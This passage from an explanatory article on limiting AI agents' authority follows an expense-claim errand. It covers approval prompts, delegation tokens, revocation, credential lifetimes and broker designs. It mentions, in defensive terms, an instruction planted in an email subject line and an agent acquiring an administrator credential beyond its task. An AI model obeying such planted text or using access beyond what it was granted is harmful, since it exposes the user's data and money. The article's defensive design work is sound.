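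In 100 trials, a call through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. The test emulated the passkey in software and involved no human, so in practice the employee's review would take far longer than the cryptography. To reduce how often she has to approve requests, SUDP also allows standing approvals that cover many operations, but the broader the approval, the more a misled agent can do with it. SUDP's security also depends on the description being complete and her device displaying it accurately.

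Password managers for agents are simpler brokers that protect the password but not the session that follows, as with 1Password and OpenAI's dots. To enforce a limit after login, the broker would also have to keep the session cookie and inspect the requests that use it.

### How often to ask

Agents can ask for approval before every call, only before risky calls, once at the start, or never. Asking before every call gives the user the most chances to stop a mistake, but it also makes the user more likely to stop reading the requests. Goel notes that repeated approvals cause fatigue and do not prevent errors in operations the user has already approved.

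Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of requests to a Gmail agent under MiniScope. Between 18% and 60% of requests led to a permission prompt, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. For 500 requests, that is 90 to 300 prompts, or roughly one to three a day. A user simulated by a language model had to confirm a quarter as often as under a system that asked about each method separately. No real people took part, so the simulation can't show how carefully a person would read the prompts after seeing many of them.

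Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping operations that belong to one decision. The employee could approve "file the Lisbon trip claim, 380 euros" once, and the system would ask again only if the agent went beyond it. Zhou and Zhang also describe two systems from other researchers that try to predict what users would allow. One learns people's preferences about sharing data. The other, Janus, applies the user's standing rules first and sends the remaining calls to an assistant that can consult her. Prediction reduces the number of prompts but introduces mistakes. A predictor that is right 95% of the time would get 25 of 500 decisions wrong. A wrong refusal wastes a minute of the user's time, while a wrong approval may lead to the loss of her data. So it would make sense to let the predictor approve reading a hotel receipt and leave payments to her.

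Surapani and colleagues propose judging such systems by false refusals and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they stop. Users will probably switch off a design that blocks every attack by asking them 300 questions.

### Agents that pass work on

If the employee's agent sends the receipts to a scanning agent, the scanner should receive less authority than the first agent had. CAPMAS does this with macaroons, which are tokens that each agent can narrow itself. Adding a restriction took about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 milliseconds to get a narrower token from a central server. The difference matters little at present, because a full request in the prototype averaged 10.8 seconds, and the language models used about 10 of them. The tokens also reduce privacy, because every agent in the chain can read the user's request in them.

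Withdrawing authority is harder when agents share helpers. Suppose the employer lets both the employee's agent and a finance agent use the same scanner, which passes foreign receipts to a translator. If the employer withdraws the employee's agent's access to the scanner, a system that cuts off everything downstream will stop the finance agent's scans too. If the translator belongs to a different company, a system that tracks only its own agents would leave the translator active.

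Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly who should lose access:

cut off = R(before) \ R(after),

where R is the set of agents that at least one valid chain of delegations connects to a trusted starting point. The sign \ removes the second set from the first. Here nobody loses access, because the scanner still has a valid chain through the finance agent. If the employer withdraws both links at once, the scanner and the translator lose access. A system that worked out each withdrawal separately and added up the results would cut off nobody.

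Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had received authority from more than one other agent. Their method, VERA, verified all 500 results. It also kept the shared agent running in all 320 cases where a simple cascading revocation would have stopped it while it still had valid authority. VERA determines which agents should lose access, but not how quickly the revocation reaches them. It also assumes that any one delegation is enough, which would be wrong for an agent that needs two people's approval.

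An agent can also gain authority during a task. It might sign up for a free receipt-scanning service and get back an API key that can create further accounts. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent allowed to spend 20 dollars on one isolated, read-only server. The payment, order and delivery all pass their checks, but the server comes with an administrator's credential.

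Zhu and Wang's design quarantines whatever the provider returns. A broker reads from the provider what the new resource can actually do and compares that with the task's limits. The agent can use the resource only after this check, and only through access that the broker controls. In tests with five kinds of resource, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang built the unsafe cases to match rules they had written and used no live providers, so the result confirms that the rules work as designed. The rules would not stop an agent that could reach a new key without going through the broker.

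### After the employee withdraws consent

Suppose the mail service's access tokens last 60 minutes, its refresh tokens last 90 days, and the expense site's cookie lasts 30 days, though real lifetimes differ widely between services. The agent signs in to both accounts at 15:00 on 30 March 2026 and gets its latest access token at 15:40. It submits the claim, and at 16:00 the employee withdraws her consent.

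| Credential | If the service cancels it and checks for cancellation | If the cancellation does not reach the service that checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Access token, 60 minutes | Stops at 16:00 | Works until 16:40, another 40 minutes |
| Refresh token, 90 days | Stops at 16:00 | Can obtain new access tokens until 15:00 on 28 June; the last one works until 16:00, 90 days after she withdrew |
| Session cookie, 30 days | Stops at 16:00 | Works until 15:00 on 29 April, another 29 days and 23 hours |

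The cookie could last more than a thousand times as long as the access token. The second column is realistic for the cookie if the employee only clears the remote browser's data, but less likely for the refresh token if she disconnects the provider on the mail service's own page.

Forty minutes can also be enough to do damage, since a program copying one message a second would get 2,400 of them. A short credential lifetime limits only how long a thief has access, so limiting what the thief can reach requires narrow permissions.

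NIST's 2025 digital identity guidelines recommend that a login session last no more than 30 days at the lowest level of assurance, and no more than 24 hours at the next level, which requires two-factor authentication. Under the 24-hour limit, a copy of the expense site's cookie would have stopped working at 15:00 the next day.

An employee who gives an agent access remains exposed after the agent last needs it, until she withdraws it. If she forgets for two weeks, the agent's calls still pass every check because its token is valid. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call from maintaining least privilege for as long as the access lasts. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that withdraws a token as soon as the subtask it served is complete, so the user doesn't have to remember to.

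Zhou and Zhang also describe requests whose outcome is unknown when the user withdraws access. If the expense site times out while the agent is filing a claim, withdrawing access prevents a second attempt but leaves it unclear whether the first succeeded. If the agent tries again before access is withdrawn, the employee may end up with two claims for 380 euros, each below the 400-euro limit but totaling 760 euros. To prevent this, the site or a broker would need to give the claim an identifier and reject any second submission that uses it.

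### The mailbox

The email part of the errand can come close to least privilege with existing scopes if a broker holds the tokens. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing limited exploration first, then requesting more access once the agent has identified what it needs. The gmail.metadata scope, which excludes message text, suits the exploration.

The broker would first give the agent only the headers of messages from the weeks around the trip. The agent would propose perhaps five likely receipts, and the employee would tick the three she wants on a page that ordinary software controls. The broker would then fetch those three messages with a gmail.readonly token that the agent never receives, and pass only them to the agent. Once the claim was submitted, the broker would revoke its refresh token and confirm that the mail service had accepted the revocation.

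A stranger could still plant an instruction in a subject line, but an agent that followed it could not open any message the user had not selected. The broker, however, could read the whole mailbox. If the agent's provider ran the broker, one break-in could expose both the broker and the agent, whereas a broker run by the user's employer would be separate from the agent. Google's log would record the broker's application, not the agent. Draft OAuth specifications for tokens that identify the agent would fix this if Google adopted them.

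### The expense site

The expense site's only login gives access to everything, so a restricted account, a broker in front of the site, or the site itself has to limit what the agent can do.

A limited account is the easiest option if the site already lets an employee name an assistant to prepare her claims. An administrator would create an assistant account for the agent, and the site's records would show the agent under its own name. The site may not offer amount limits for assistants, but a role that can only save drafts does not need one, because the employee would check the 380 euros and submit the claim herself. The administrator would end the agent's access by disabling its account, which would leave hers unchanged.

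If the site has no such role, a broker could keep the employee's session cookie and sit between the remote browser and the site. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, a system that intercepts a browser's web requests and links actions such as a purchase to the requests that carry them out. A broker for the expense site could do the same, letting the agent load the form and upload attachments but holding the final request until the employee approved the amount. It would reject any claim above 400 euros and any attempt to change her bank details. Someone would have to identify what each request does and update the rules whenever the site changed, so this would suit an employer with hundreds of staff using the same site better than one person. The site's records would still name only the employee.

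The cleanest fix would be for the site to issue tokens that name both the agent and the employee and include the 400-euro limit, and to enforce that limit itself.

| Part | Mailbox with a broker | Expense site: limited account | Expense site: broker | Expense site: change by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | In the broker's records | Its own account | In the broker's records | In the token |
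| Permissions | Three chosen messages | Drafts only | One claim, at most 400 euros | One claim, at most 400 euros |
| Access ends | When the claim is in | When the administrator disables the account | When the claim is in | When the token expires or the site cancels it |
| Credential hidden from the model | Yes | Only if a broker or secure form handles the login | Yes | Only if a broker holds the token |
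| Employee's approval | Ticks the messages | Submits the draft | Approves the final amount | Approves the limit, or each claim |
| Log that names the agent | The broker's | The site's | The broker's | The site's |
| Revocation | Broker revokes its tokens | Administrator disables the account | Broker logs out of the site | Site cancels the token |

In all three arrangements for the expense site, a forged hotel receipt for 390 euros could still reach the claim form, because none of the permissions depends on whether a receipt is genuine. The employee, or whoever reviews claims for her employer, would have to notice it.

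Until her employer or the site's operator offers one of these, she can keep the agent out of the expense site by having it collect the receipts and write out the figures, then filing the claim herself. Filing takes her a few minutes and leaves no session on anyone else's server.
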